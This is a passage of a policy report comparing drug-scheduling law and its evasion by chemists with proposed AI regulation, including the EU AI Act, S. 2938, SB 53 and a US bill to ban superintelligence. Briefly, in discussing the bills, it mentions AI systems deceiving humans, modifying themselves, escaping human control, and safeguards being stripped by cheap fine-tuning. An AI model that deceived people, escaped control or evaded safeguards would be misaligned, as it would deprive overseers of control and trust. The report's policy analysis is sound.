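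Chemists have already found ways around the new definition. One of the compounds detected in 2022, ADB-INACA, is outside both the Chinese and British class definitions because it lacks the "tail" that other members of the family have. *Study of the Metabolic Profiles of “Indazole-3-Carboxamide” and “Isatin Acyl Hydrazone” (OXIZID)* describes another group, the OXIZIDs, which have a different core and have appeared in the United States, China and Singapore. The Munich study found fewer positive cases after Germany's class-wide law of 2016, but compounds outside the law's definition appeared within two weeks.

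In *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material*, Pasin, Nedahl and colleagues (2022) partly credit class-wide laws for a decline in the number of new drugs reported in Europe each year. They also warn that these laws push makers towards compounds that are initially harder for laboratories to detect. Some of the decline could therefore be due to new drugs that nobody has recognised yet.

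### Fentanyl relatives after the 2018 order

The DEA's 2018 order covered thousands of fentanyl-related substances at once. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) compares police laboratory reports from the two years before the order with those from 2018 and 2019.

| Laboratory reports | 2016–17 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl analogues not listed by name | 7,058 | 787 |
| 11 analogues that the DEA listed by name shortly before the order | Not given separately | 5,065 |
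| All fentanyl analogues and related compounds | 28,464 | 43,967 |

Much of the 89% fall in the first row comes from reclassification. The 11 analogues left that category when the DEA listed them by name, but people kept selling them. Adding their reports back gives 5,852 for 2018–19, a fall of about 17%. That estimate is rough because GAO doesn't say how many of the earlier reports involved the same 11 drugs.

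The drop in new analogues is better evidence that the order worked. The DEA identified 26 from 2016 to January 2018, but only 12 in the next two and a half years. Those 12 were also rare. Acryl fentanyl, one of the earlier 26, was reported more than four times as often as all 12 combined.

DEA officials believe the order was the main reason. Chemists had less incentive to invent a variant that would be illegal from the start. However, GAO did not determine the cause. China introduced its own class-wide ban at about the same time, in May 2019, and police priorities, prices and laboratory methods may also have changed.

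Traffickers could also sell fentanyl itself or an analogue already on the list. Reports of all analogues and related compounds rose by 54%, and more than 50,000 Americans died from synthetic opioids in the year to July 2020. The order may well have stopped traffickers from inventing new analogues, but the opioid trade continued.

The trade also moved from China to Mexico. US customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China in fiscal 2018 and 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. But seizures from China had already dropped from 76 in December 2017 to 3 in May 2018, a year before China's ban took effect. Traffickers might have been anticipating the ban or reacting to American enforcement, and GAO could not separate these explanations.

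Prosecutors had brought only eight cases under the new class-wide provision by December 2020, compared with at least 388 cases involving some fentanyl analogue in fiscal 2019 and 2020. The number could be low because the order deterred people, or because prosecutors preferred to charge dealers over another drug in the same mixture.

### The nitazenes

Researchers differ in how confidently they blame fentanyl bans for the rise of the nitazenes. *Collaborative harm reduction efforts lead to the first detection of 5-cyano isotodesnitazene* claims that restrictions on fentanyl led to the emergence of nitazenes. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* reports only an association between class-wide fentanyl bans and new opioids unrelated to fentanyl.

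The timing fits, because American toxicologists began finding isotonitazene in 2019, the year after the DEA's order. *Old Drugs and New Challenges* also describes a plausible mechanism. As regulators listed more fentanyl analogues, underground chemists appear to have searched old pharmacology research for other opioids. A Swiss company had developed nitazenes in the 1950s while looking for a safer alternative to morphine.

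The same replacement then happened among the nitazenes. The DEA banned isotonitazene in August 2020. In Tennessee, deaths involving nitazenes rose from 10 that year to 42 in 2021, and *Nitazenes*, a review, reports that metonitazene accounted for 85.7% of the 2021 deaths. The DEA did not list metonitazene until April 2022. But *Notes from the Field* (Roberts, Korona-Bailey and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) says that nobody knew how common nitazene deaths were across the United States, so the Tennessee figures may not represent the country.

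The spread of nitazenes in Europe is harder to attribute to the American ban. Ten countries detected more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes in 2024, compared with 380 in 2022, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's *European Drug Report 2026*. In England and Wales, nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before (WHBL, June 2026). This growth came four to six years after the DEA's order, in a market where the usual illicit opioid had been heroin rather than fentanyl.

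China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* reports that this may be redirecting the market towards other drugs, and that laboratories have identified nine new members of the orphine family. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* notes that orphines had already appeared in Europe in 2024, so the ban did not introduce them, though it may have helped them spread.

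### Mephedrone in Britain

Few studies measure whether a ban reduced the number of people taking a drug. The best-known example is the ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that people in Britain could buy legally online until April 2010. *Mapping novel psychoactive substances policy in the EU* describes the pressure on the government after the media linked the drug to the deaths of two teenagers.

Among people aged 16 to 24, mephedrone use fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017. *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone on mood, cognition*, which cites these figures, describes the ban as only "possibly partly" responsible. Mephedrone had become popular partly because MDMA and cocaine were scarce and of poor quality, so some users may have gone back to those drugs when the supply improved. The 2010/11 figure covers the year that began with the ban, so without comparable figures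 for earlier years, we can't tell whether use had already peaked.

Some people kept taking mephedrone after it was banned. *New non-randomised model to assess the prevalence of discriminating behaviour* reports that online shops appeared to keep selling similar substances under new brand names. *Mephedrone and Its Metabolites* reports that mephedrone-related deaths in London and south-east England rose from 22 in 2014 to 34 in 2015, and that men who have sex with men accounted for 68% of the 2015 deaths. At one Warsaw hospital, admissions after mephedrone binges increased steadily between 2010 and 2018, although the drug was illegal throughout the European Union from December 2010.

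These findings are compatible if casual users gave up while a smaller group took more. A ban probably has the most effect on people who would buy a drug from a legal shop but not from a dealer. Similarly, banning an AI model would probably deter most ordinary customers but have less effect on someone who wanted it for a cyberattack.

### Banning by effect, or until proved safe

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines the drugs it covers by their effects, which avoids the problem of chemical definitions. It prohibits producing or supplying any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Parliament exempted alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Possession for personal use is legal outside prisons, unless an older law controls the drug.

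A chemist can't escape this law by changing a molecule's structure. American judges thought it absurd to treat coffee as an analogue because of its effects, and Parliament dealt with the same problem by writing exemptions. But the Act did not quickly end deaths from synthetic cannabinoids. British detections rose from 18 in 2016, the year the Act took effect, to 79 in 2018. Detections might have risen even faster without the Act, and death figures do not show how many people gave up the drugs when shops stopped selling them.

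Congress has considered a similar approach for opioids. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) describes a 2019 bill that would have put "mu opioid receptor agonists" in Schedule I. This class is defined by how the drugs act in the body, so the bill would probably have covered the nitazenes whatever their structure.

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act 2013 required companies to prove to a regulator that a product posed no more than a low risk of harm before they could sell it. Parliament let some existing products stay on sale at first, but withdrew that permission in May 2014 after public complaints. It also barred the regulator from relying on animal tests to approve a product. That left companies with no practical way to prove low risk, and no product appears to have won full approval since.

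An AI law based on the British Act would ban any system with a given dangerous ability, however its developer had built it. This approach suits superintelligence because nobody can describe its design yet. The law would need to exempt ordinary coding models, as the British Act exempts coffee.

A law based on New Zealand's would require developers to prove that a system was safe. As the evaluations of Astra showed, AI testers can't yet do that reliably, so a strict regulator would never approve a powerful system. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might welcome that, but Congress should decide openly whether to impose a ban instead of creating one through a test that no developer can pass.

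### What a listing lets the government control

Scheduling a drug puts its lawful supply under supervision. The Congressional Research Service divides the CSA's controls into registration rules, for people who handle drugs lawfully, and trafficking rules, for everyone else. Breaking the registration rules is usually not a crime.

Manufacturers, distributors, researchers, doctors and pharmacies must register with the DEA. A registration lasts one to three years, and a company needs a separate one for each place where it makes, distributes or dispenses drugs. Researchers must limit access to their drug supplies to as few authorised employees as possible.

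The DEA sets yearly production quotas for drugs in Schedules I and II. Under 21 U.S.C. 826, it estimates how much of each drug the country needs for medicine, research, exports and reserve stocks, then divides the total among registered makers. A quota limits how much of a lawfully made drug can be diverted to illegal use, but it does not affect production in illegal laboratories.

Controls on ingredients are meant to affect those laboratories too. The CSA puts chemicals with lawful uses on two separate lists. List I contains chemicals important for making controlled drugs, and List II contains others that drug makers use, such as acetone. The DEA wrongly banned benzylfentanyl as a drug in 1985, and put it on List I in 2020 because chemists can use it to make fentanyl.

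The DEA's power to schedule immediate precursors without the usual findings goes further, but it is narrow. Under the definition in 21 U.S.C. 802, a precursor must meet three conditions:

- It is the main compound used to make a controlled drug, or people produce it primarily for that purpose.
- It is the immediate chemical step before the drug.
- Controlling it is necessary to prevent or limit the drug's manufacture.

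The DEA used this power in 2010 to put ANPP, an immediate precursor of fentanyl, in Schedule II. But drug makers find substitutes for ingredients just as they do for drugs. GAO describes "pre-precursors", chemicals that makers design to avoid existing controls and later convert into a listed ingredient. EUDA calls switching ingredients a "reactive replacement strategy".

### The burden on research

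Researchers need approval from their institution, their state and the DEA before they can study a Schedule I drug. The FDA also reviews the science. Officials at the National Institutes of Health told GAO that the whole process can take more than a year.

The federal part was faster for fentanyl-related substances. The DEA took a median of 56 days to answer a complete application, with a range of 19 to 216 days. It approved all 28 researchers who applied between 2018 and 2020. DEA officials cited the 819 researchers with active Schedule I registrations as evidence that scientists who want to do this work can do it.

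Those figures leave out people who never applied. Research organisations told GAO that students and junior scientists choose other topics to avoid the paperwork. One researcher at a small institution had no registration because nobody there could help him manage the process. Of the Schedule I applications submitted in 2019, 70% were incomplete at first.

Critics say the government puts a drug in Schedule I because it has no accepted medical use, and the restrictions then make it harder to find one. The DEA disputes this and says its rules have not impeded research on fentanyl-related substances.

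Congress used the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 to simplify the rules for all Schedule I research:

- Researchers with funding from HHS or the Department of Veterans Affairs, or with the FDA's permission to test an experimental drug, can notify the DEA instead of making a full application. They can start within 30 days if they already hold a Schedule I or II registration. The DEA has 45 days to respond to anyone else.
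- Colleagues can work under one researcher's registration, and it can cover several sites that the same institution runs in one city or county.
- A researcher who already has a Schedule I registration can continue studying a drug after the government lists it, but must apply to cover it within 90 days.
- Researchers can make small amounts of a drug for their own studies without registering as manufacturers.

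The Act did not create a faster way to remove harmless compounds. A group of federal agencies had recommended one to Congress, under which HHS would have to consider only four of the eight factors and the DEA would have 90 days to act if HHS found no potential for abuse. Congress left it out, so the ordinary process still applies.

### The same tools applied to AI

None of these controls requires a chemical definition, so Congress could adapt them to AI. The AI versions in the table are inferences from the drug rules.

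| Drug control | AI version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of handlers | Licences for developers, large data centres and anyone who holds listed weights | Some people will keep copies without registering |
| Stock records | A record of every authorised copy and training run | Stealing weights leaves the original in place |
| Production quotas | A limit on the computing used to train or run a listed system | Does not limit downloads |
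| Listed chemicals | Reports on sales of advanced chips and large rentals of computing | Chips last for years and can change hands |
| Immediate precursors | Control of a model one training step from a listed one | Researchers may not recognise the last step |
| Research registration | Supervised access for safety researchers | A leak can't be reversed |

Chips are the most promising place to start. Drug makers can buy acetone almost anywhere, but only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous number of them.

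An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a training run can realistically get about 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days. A developer would find it very difficult to buy, house and power that many chips secretly.

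Sales records would not be enough, though, because a chip can train models for years after it is sold, whereas a chemist uses up an ingredient and has to buy more. The agency would need to know where large numbers of chips were and inspect the data centres that housed them. Cloud companies would also have to report customers who rented enough computing for a large training run, as chemical sellers report purchases.

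Regulators should treat chips like listed chemicals, not immediate precursors, because chips have many lawful uses. The closest match to an immediate precursor is a checkpoint, a copy of a model that its developer saves partway through training. A late checkpoint of a listed model would meet the CSA's three conditions for an immediate precursor. A general-purpose model that somebody could fine-tune into a dangerous one would often fail the first condition, because its developer made it mainly for other purposes.

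Model weights are much harder to control than a drug. If someone steals a kilogram of fentanyl from a warehouse, the next stock count will show that it is gone. A thief who copies a weights file leaves the original behind, so the agency would have to rely on access logs, limits on outgoing data and a small number of authorised staff. It would need to require these measures before training finished, because the weights exist by then.

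A quota could still limit what a company does with its own copy. The agency might permit a listed model to run only in certain data centres and cap the computing it could use. That would limit how many tasks the model could work on at once, though a single task might still be catastrophic.

Safety researchers would need a way to get authorized from the system's first day. Many of them now study open models on their own computers without asking permission. If an agency listed one of those models, a student who had a copy could be committing a crime as soon as the listing took effect, unless the statute let existing research continue, as the 2025 drug rules do. Letting a university's registration cover all its researchers would also prevent the gap that GAO found between large and small institutions.

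The rules should depend on what the researcher needs. Someone who only asks a model questions could use the developer's servers after sending the agency a short notice. Someone who wants to fine-tune the model or examine its weights would need a secure facility. DEA officials knew of no case of fentanyl-related substances leaking from approved researchers, which suggests that careful access can work, although a mistake with model weights would be much harder to correct.

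### Would AI be easier or harder to control than drugs?

Frontier AI developers are easier to control because there are few of them. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that there are five to ten such firms in America, while the DEA's new marijuana system alone includes hundreds of dispensaries. These firms also have known addresses, valuable businesses and customers who want a lawful supplier. For the same reasons, the DEA has the most influence over pharmaceutical companies and far less over hidden laboratories.

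That advantage may not last, because training a model to a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. If better methods cut the compute for the example above by a factor of 100, a developer would need only 290 chips, which many companies could afford. An agency that wanted to keep controlling the same capability would have to lower its threshold repeatedly and license many more organisations each time, and its control would still become less effective.

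Work can also move abroad, as fentanyl production apparently did. A foreign developer could train a comparable model outside the agency's reach, then publish the weights for Americans to download. Chips are harder to move than software, but people can use them remotely from another country. An AI schedule would therefore need export controls that covered remote access, and probably agreements with other countries. The largest fall in the British cannabinoid figures came after China, the source of much of the supply, banned the class.

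A success rate that is good enough for a drug ban can also be too low for a ban on superintelligence. A drug law that prevents nine deaths out of ten does a great deal of good, but if a ban stops nine out of ten developers from building a superintelligent system, the tenth could still cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

Partial success is worth more for the AI systems that exist now. A rule that kept a strong hacking model from most criminals for a year would give software companies time to fix the flaws the model could find. The rule might also delay the more capable systems that developers would build using the model. The drug evidence better supports using an AI schedule to gain time in this way than using one to stop anyone from ever building a particular system.

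## Which AI laws and bills already let an agency decide what is covered?

The European Union (EU)'s AI Act already contains something like a schedule for AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can put a model into a stricter legal category after weighing a list of criteria. The American proposals would give agencies less power. One would let the Energy Secretary suggest a new definition, which Congress would have to enact, and another would define superintelligence in the statute itself.

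### How the EU designates a model

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can perform many different tasks. Its strictest rules for them apply only to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can enter that category in two ways:

1. It has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
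2. The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do this even if the model is below the compute threshold.

The first way relies on developers to report their own models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, so the duty can begin before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.

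The second way resembles ordinary drug scheduling. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission must consider:

- the number of parameters (weights)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- the results of benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
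- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 businesses there are registered users
- the number of registered end users

Only one of the Annex's seven criteria directly concerns what the model can do. Four concern how it was made or what it handles, and two concern how many users it has, regardless of whether anyone has misused it. A harmless model could therefore look worse because it was popular, as marijuana did under the DEA's measure of abuse potential. But the Annex has no equivalent of "accepted medical use", so the Commission does not have to decide whether a model is useful before grading its danger.

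The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can prompt a decision, as HHS can, but it lacks HHS's power to veto one, and the Commission may ignore its alerts.

A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again after another six months. This is much quicker than the drug petitions that took years. The developer can also challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

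As of the end of 2025, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model on its own initiative. It has had little need to, because the largest models cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold anyway. The power will matter more as training becomes more efficient and developers can reach the same capability below the threshold.

Compared with drug law, the scheme is weakest in how it treats modified models. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Someone can usually remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that compute, and doing so would not give them a provider's duties under the guidelines.

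A designated model can stay on the market, but its developer has to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These rules are closer to those for registered drug companies than to Schedule I.

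### Who may change a threshold?

The Commission can amend both the 10^25 threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII through a "delegated act". Such a rule takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The DEA has no comparable power, because only Congress can change the eight factors or the findings for each schedule. The EU's approach keeps the criteria current, but it also lets the Commission rewrite the criteria it applies.

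The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, does almost the reverse. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition by rule, in principle even one based on measured capability instead of compute, but it would have no effect until Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

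A joint resolution needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, like an ordinary bill. In practice, the Secretary could draft a definition for Congress, but the old number would stay in force if Congress did nothing.

Suppose better methods let a developer use 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model as capable as one that used to take 10^26. The new model would be below both thresholds. The Commission could designate that one model under Annex XIII while it worked on a lower threshold for everyone. The Energy Secretary could not lower the bill's threshold without a vote in Congress, and the bill provides no way to designate a single model.

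There is a reasonable argument for requiring the vote. Deciding which companies must give the government their most valuable secrets is a major political choice, and a secretary who could change the threshold alone might use it to reward or punish particular firms. But Congress would probably be too slow to update a threshold that can go out of date within a year or two.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is a milder version of the same idea. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update these definitions.

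The department has to consider whether a developer can know before training a model that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible requirements for any definition, and the CSA has nothing like them. A compute threshold makes coverage easy to predict, because a developer has to plan and pay for the compute in advance, but a capability threshold makes it hard to predict.

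President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to giving an American agency the Commission's flexibility. It required the Commerce Secretary to define which models developers had to report to the government, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold was lower because a relatively small specialised model might still help somebody design a pathogen. Commerce proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

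Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release review is voluntary (ExecutiveGov, *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), so who defines a covered model matters much less.

### A test that nobody has to pass

S. 2938 would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over code, training data, weights and details of the training process on request. Anyone who refused could not deploy the system and would be fined at least $1 million a day.

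The duty applies earlier in development than most, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who has taken steps to start a training run. The definition also includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. The programme could therefore examine an unfinished model, as well as a version that somebody else had modified.

But the bill would let a developer that cooperated fully release its model even after receiving a report that the model was likely to escape human control. The programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later legislation. Within 360 days the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing, and then update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

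This corresponds to the evaluation HHS does before making a recommendation, but it doesn't include the power to recommend controls on a particular model. It would still be valuable because it would give testers a right to the weights.

Some of the definitions are too broad to support a ban. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A chatbot that answered in French when a user asked for English would be behaving contrary to its instructions. A definition this broad does little harm when the agency is only collecting data, but it would cause serious problems if Congress later attached a penalty to it.

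The bill also defines artificial superintelligence but does not ban it. The Energy Department would study whether systems might reach that level and develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". In March 2026, BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, listed the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee.

### How Sanders and Casar changed their definition

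Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make superintelligence illegal by statute, so no agency would have to add it to a list. The ban's scope therefore depends heavily on the bill's definition of superintelligence, which changed during September. Their early summary covered systems that merely equalled people, but their September 23 announcement, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition.

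| | Early September summary | September 23 announcement | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them | Exceeds them | Matches or exceeds them |
| Range | "Broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" | "Most domains or tasks" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to qualify | Covered | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Danger to humanity | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government | No separate test |
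| Conditions | Intelligence or danger | Intelligence or danger | Intelligence, long-term autonomy and potential to change itself beyond human control, all together |

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill's text still covers any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

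The change from "match" to "exceed" is an improvement. If a system equals people at 60 of 100 kinds of task and beats them at another 30, the early summary would cover it, because it matches or exceeds them at 90. The later wording would not, because it exceeds them at only 30, which is not "most". Dropping "undermining" also helps, because a model that wrote effective propaganda might arguably undermine a government without being able to overthrow one.

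The example works only because it starts with a fixed list of 100 tasks. The sponsors' summaries contain no such list and leave unclear whether "human" means an average person or the best expert in each field. A general-purpose model already outperforms most people at many written tasks, but the best specialists may still do better. A court could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on which people it compared the model with.

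Caleb Max, who heads a trade group that favours business-friendly AI laws, objected to the bill on this basis. According to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish news report, he thinks some company executives might say they have already crossed the bill's threshold, which would turn the bill into a ban on AI in practice. He also called the penalties badly defined and probably unconstitutional.

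ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, praised the sponsors for the other half of the definition, the ability to defeat the federal government, because it doesn't require Congress to predict how a superintelligence would work. That is a strong advantage over any definition based on design. Defining superintelligence by ability also partly answers the complaint that outcome-based bans come too late, since a system can have the ability before it causes any harm.

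Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government, so a jury would have to convict on the evidence of smaller tests and experts' predictions. The danger half describes the real concern better than the human-performance half, but it would be much harder to prove in time. The human-performance half is vague, but it can at least be measured once somebody chooses the tasks.

### Are the warning signs banned too?

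The bill also describes "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems that have them. They include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. TRT Haber also lists the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. A consultant who helped draft the bill told reporters that it was meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Casar said the same on a press call, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

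Stan describes a weaker rule. In her account of the sponsors' section-by-section summary, a system's ability to change its own functions is a warning sign for the government to watch. A developer whose model shows such a characteristic can then expect more scrutiny, whereas under a ban the developer may have to stop work.

Casar's statement in the September 23 announcement supports the stricter reading because it promises to "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons or replacing humans in AI development. According to the same announcement, models can already create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI.

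*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. This is a good objection if the bill prohibits those traits outright. "Deceive humans" is an especially easy criterion to meet, since a model that bluffs in a card game does that. But for the other traits, the sponsors might well accept that the bill would cover existing systems. They think some existing capabilities are too dangerous, and their bill would require the new department to supervise the removal of such capabilities.

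The word "precursor" is also much looser in the bill than in drug law. The bill's list mixes abilities that might lead to superintelligence, such as automating AI research, with dangers that need not lead there. A model that can help with a biological weapon deserves control because of the weapon, but calling it a precursor would force the government to argue about whether it leads to superintelligence.

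### The pause and the new department

The bill would pause work on advanced systems until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready. Stan reports that it defines these as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU's presumption uses the same threshold, but it requires developers to notify the Commission and manage risks rather than pause work.

The threshold of 10^25 operations would cover much smaller projects than S. 2938 would. At the rate worked out earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, reaching it would take about 2,900 chips running for 100 days, a tenth of the number needed for 10^26. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI. Most specialised programs would fall far below the threshold, but the bill would stop work on frontier models and on many that were no longer at the frontier.

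As Stan describes it, the pause would start at once and have no fixed end date, lasting until the department had a full staff and clear rules. A president who wanted a permanent pause could leave posts empty, and one who opposed the law could end the pause early by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. A fixed expiry date, like that of a temporary drug order, would put pressure on the department to finish its work, though supporters of the pause could fairly reply that the danger may still exist by then.

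After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, in addition to its reviews of their plans and releases. This is closer to the FDA's approval of medicines than to drug scheduling.

As the sponsors' summaries describe it, the Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board has no veto over the department's decisions, so it would be weaker than HHS. A department that wanted to block a safe model for political reasons could listen to the board and still block it.

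### Who decides that a system is superintelligent?

The September 23 announcement makes the department responsible for "enforcing a prohibition" and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Someone would have to decide that a system met the definition before ordering its destruction, but the announcement does not identify who would decide or what procedure they would follow. How closely the bill resembled the CSA would depend on those details.

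If the department could designate systems, it would hold a proceeding, make findings and publish the result. A later prosecution could then focus on whether the defendant had built or kept a designated system, much as a heroin case focuses on whether the powder was heroin. Without that power, prosecutors would have to prove to a jury in every case that the system met the statutory definition. Each side would call experts on what counts as "most domains", much as in a dispute under the Analogue Act.

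The charter requirement would reduce the problem. The department could reject a development plan without proving that the resulting system would be superintelligent, and building the system without approval would be a simpler offence to prove. If a company hid its project and prosecutors charged it with making superintelligence, they would still have to prove that the system was superintelligent.

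The question matters because individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison sentence with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But people can find out in advance whether a material is plutonium, while someone training a new model may not know until afterwards that it outperforms people in most domains. With an advance ruling from the department, honest developers would have an answer before they risked prison.

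### Why do supporters want a ban?

Sanders and Casar argue that they are holding companies to promises the companies have already made. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their safeguards proved inadequate. The sponsors believe none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. OpenAI's pauses this year suggest that this claim is too sweeping, but a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, so there is still a case for having someone outside the company decide.

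The sponsors also have some support inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". A software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. These endorsements show that some people who know the technology well take the danger seriously, but they don't help much with deciding where to draw the legal line.

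Other people who share the concern want a different law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, agreed that Congress needs to act quickly but objected that the bill ignores other ways to prevent harm, such as independent organisations that would verify companies' safety practices. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft that includes the same idea and defines "independent verification organization" alongside terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk".

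Verification would work well for known risks that a company can reduce. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because a verifier would need a standard for judging such a system safe, and none exists. Verifiers could check ordinary frontier models, with a statutory ban covering anything beyond them.

### After the November elections

The Senate bill (S. 5493) and the House bill (H.R. 10538) were both still in committee after Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Sanders and Casar had said the bill should be a top priority if their side won. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause and a ban, and argued that action "can't wait until 2027".

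Both bills and S. 2938 expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably need to introduce them again. The Democratic majorities make hearings and committee votes more likely. But Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", so he would presumably veto a ban, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

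Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill faces a similar obstacle, because the government has declined to support a ban there.

### Which parts of drug law do these texts contain?

The EU comes closest to ordinary scheduling, with published criteria, decisions about individual models and a way to ask for removal. Its test of "equivalent" capabilities is also a little like an analogue rule based on effect alone, because a model with a new design can qualify if it is as capable as the leading models. But the Commission decides this in advance, so a developer doesn't have to wait for a criminal trial to learn whether its model is covered.

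The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act resembles Congress's own listing of drugs in 1970 because its sponsors want to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for an agency's findings. The bill also includes something like a precursor rule, although accounts of that rule conflict. S. 2938 would set up only the technical evaluation that a scheduling system needs. California's law provides for regular review of its definitions, which the CSA does not.

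None of these texts gives a scientific body HHS's power to block a listing, and none has a counterpart to the temporary scheduling order. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but only to enforce existing duties. Sanders and Casar's pause is immediate, but it applies to every advanced system regardless of the evidence about any one of them.

The table compares the main texts with the CSA. The entries for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act follow the sponsors' summaries and press reports.

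| | CSA | EU AI Act | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered | DEA, or Congress by statute | Developers report; Commission can designate | Congress; Energy Secretary can propose a new definition | Congress defines superintelligence; power to designate systems unclear | Legislature |
| Criteria | Eight factors, then findings on abuse, medical use and dependence | 10^25 FLOP presumption, or seven criteria | More than 10^26 operations | Performance above humans or ability to destroy or disempower humanity; 10^25 operations for the pause | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
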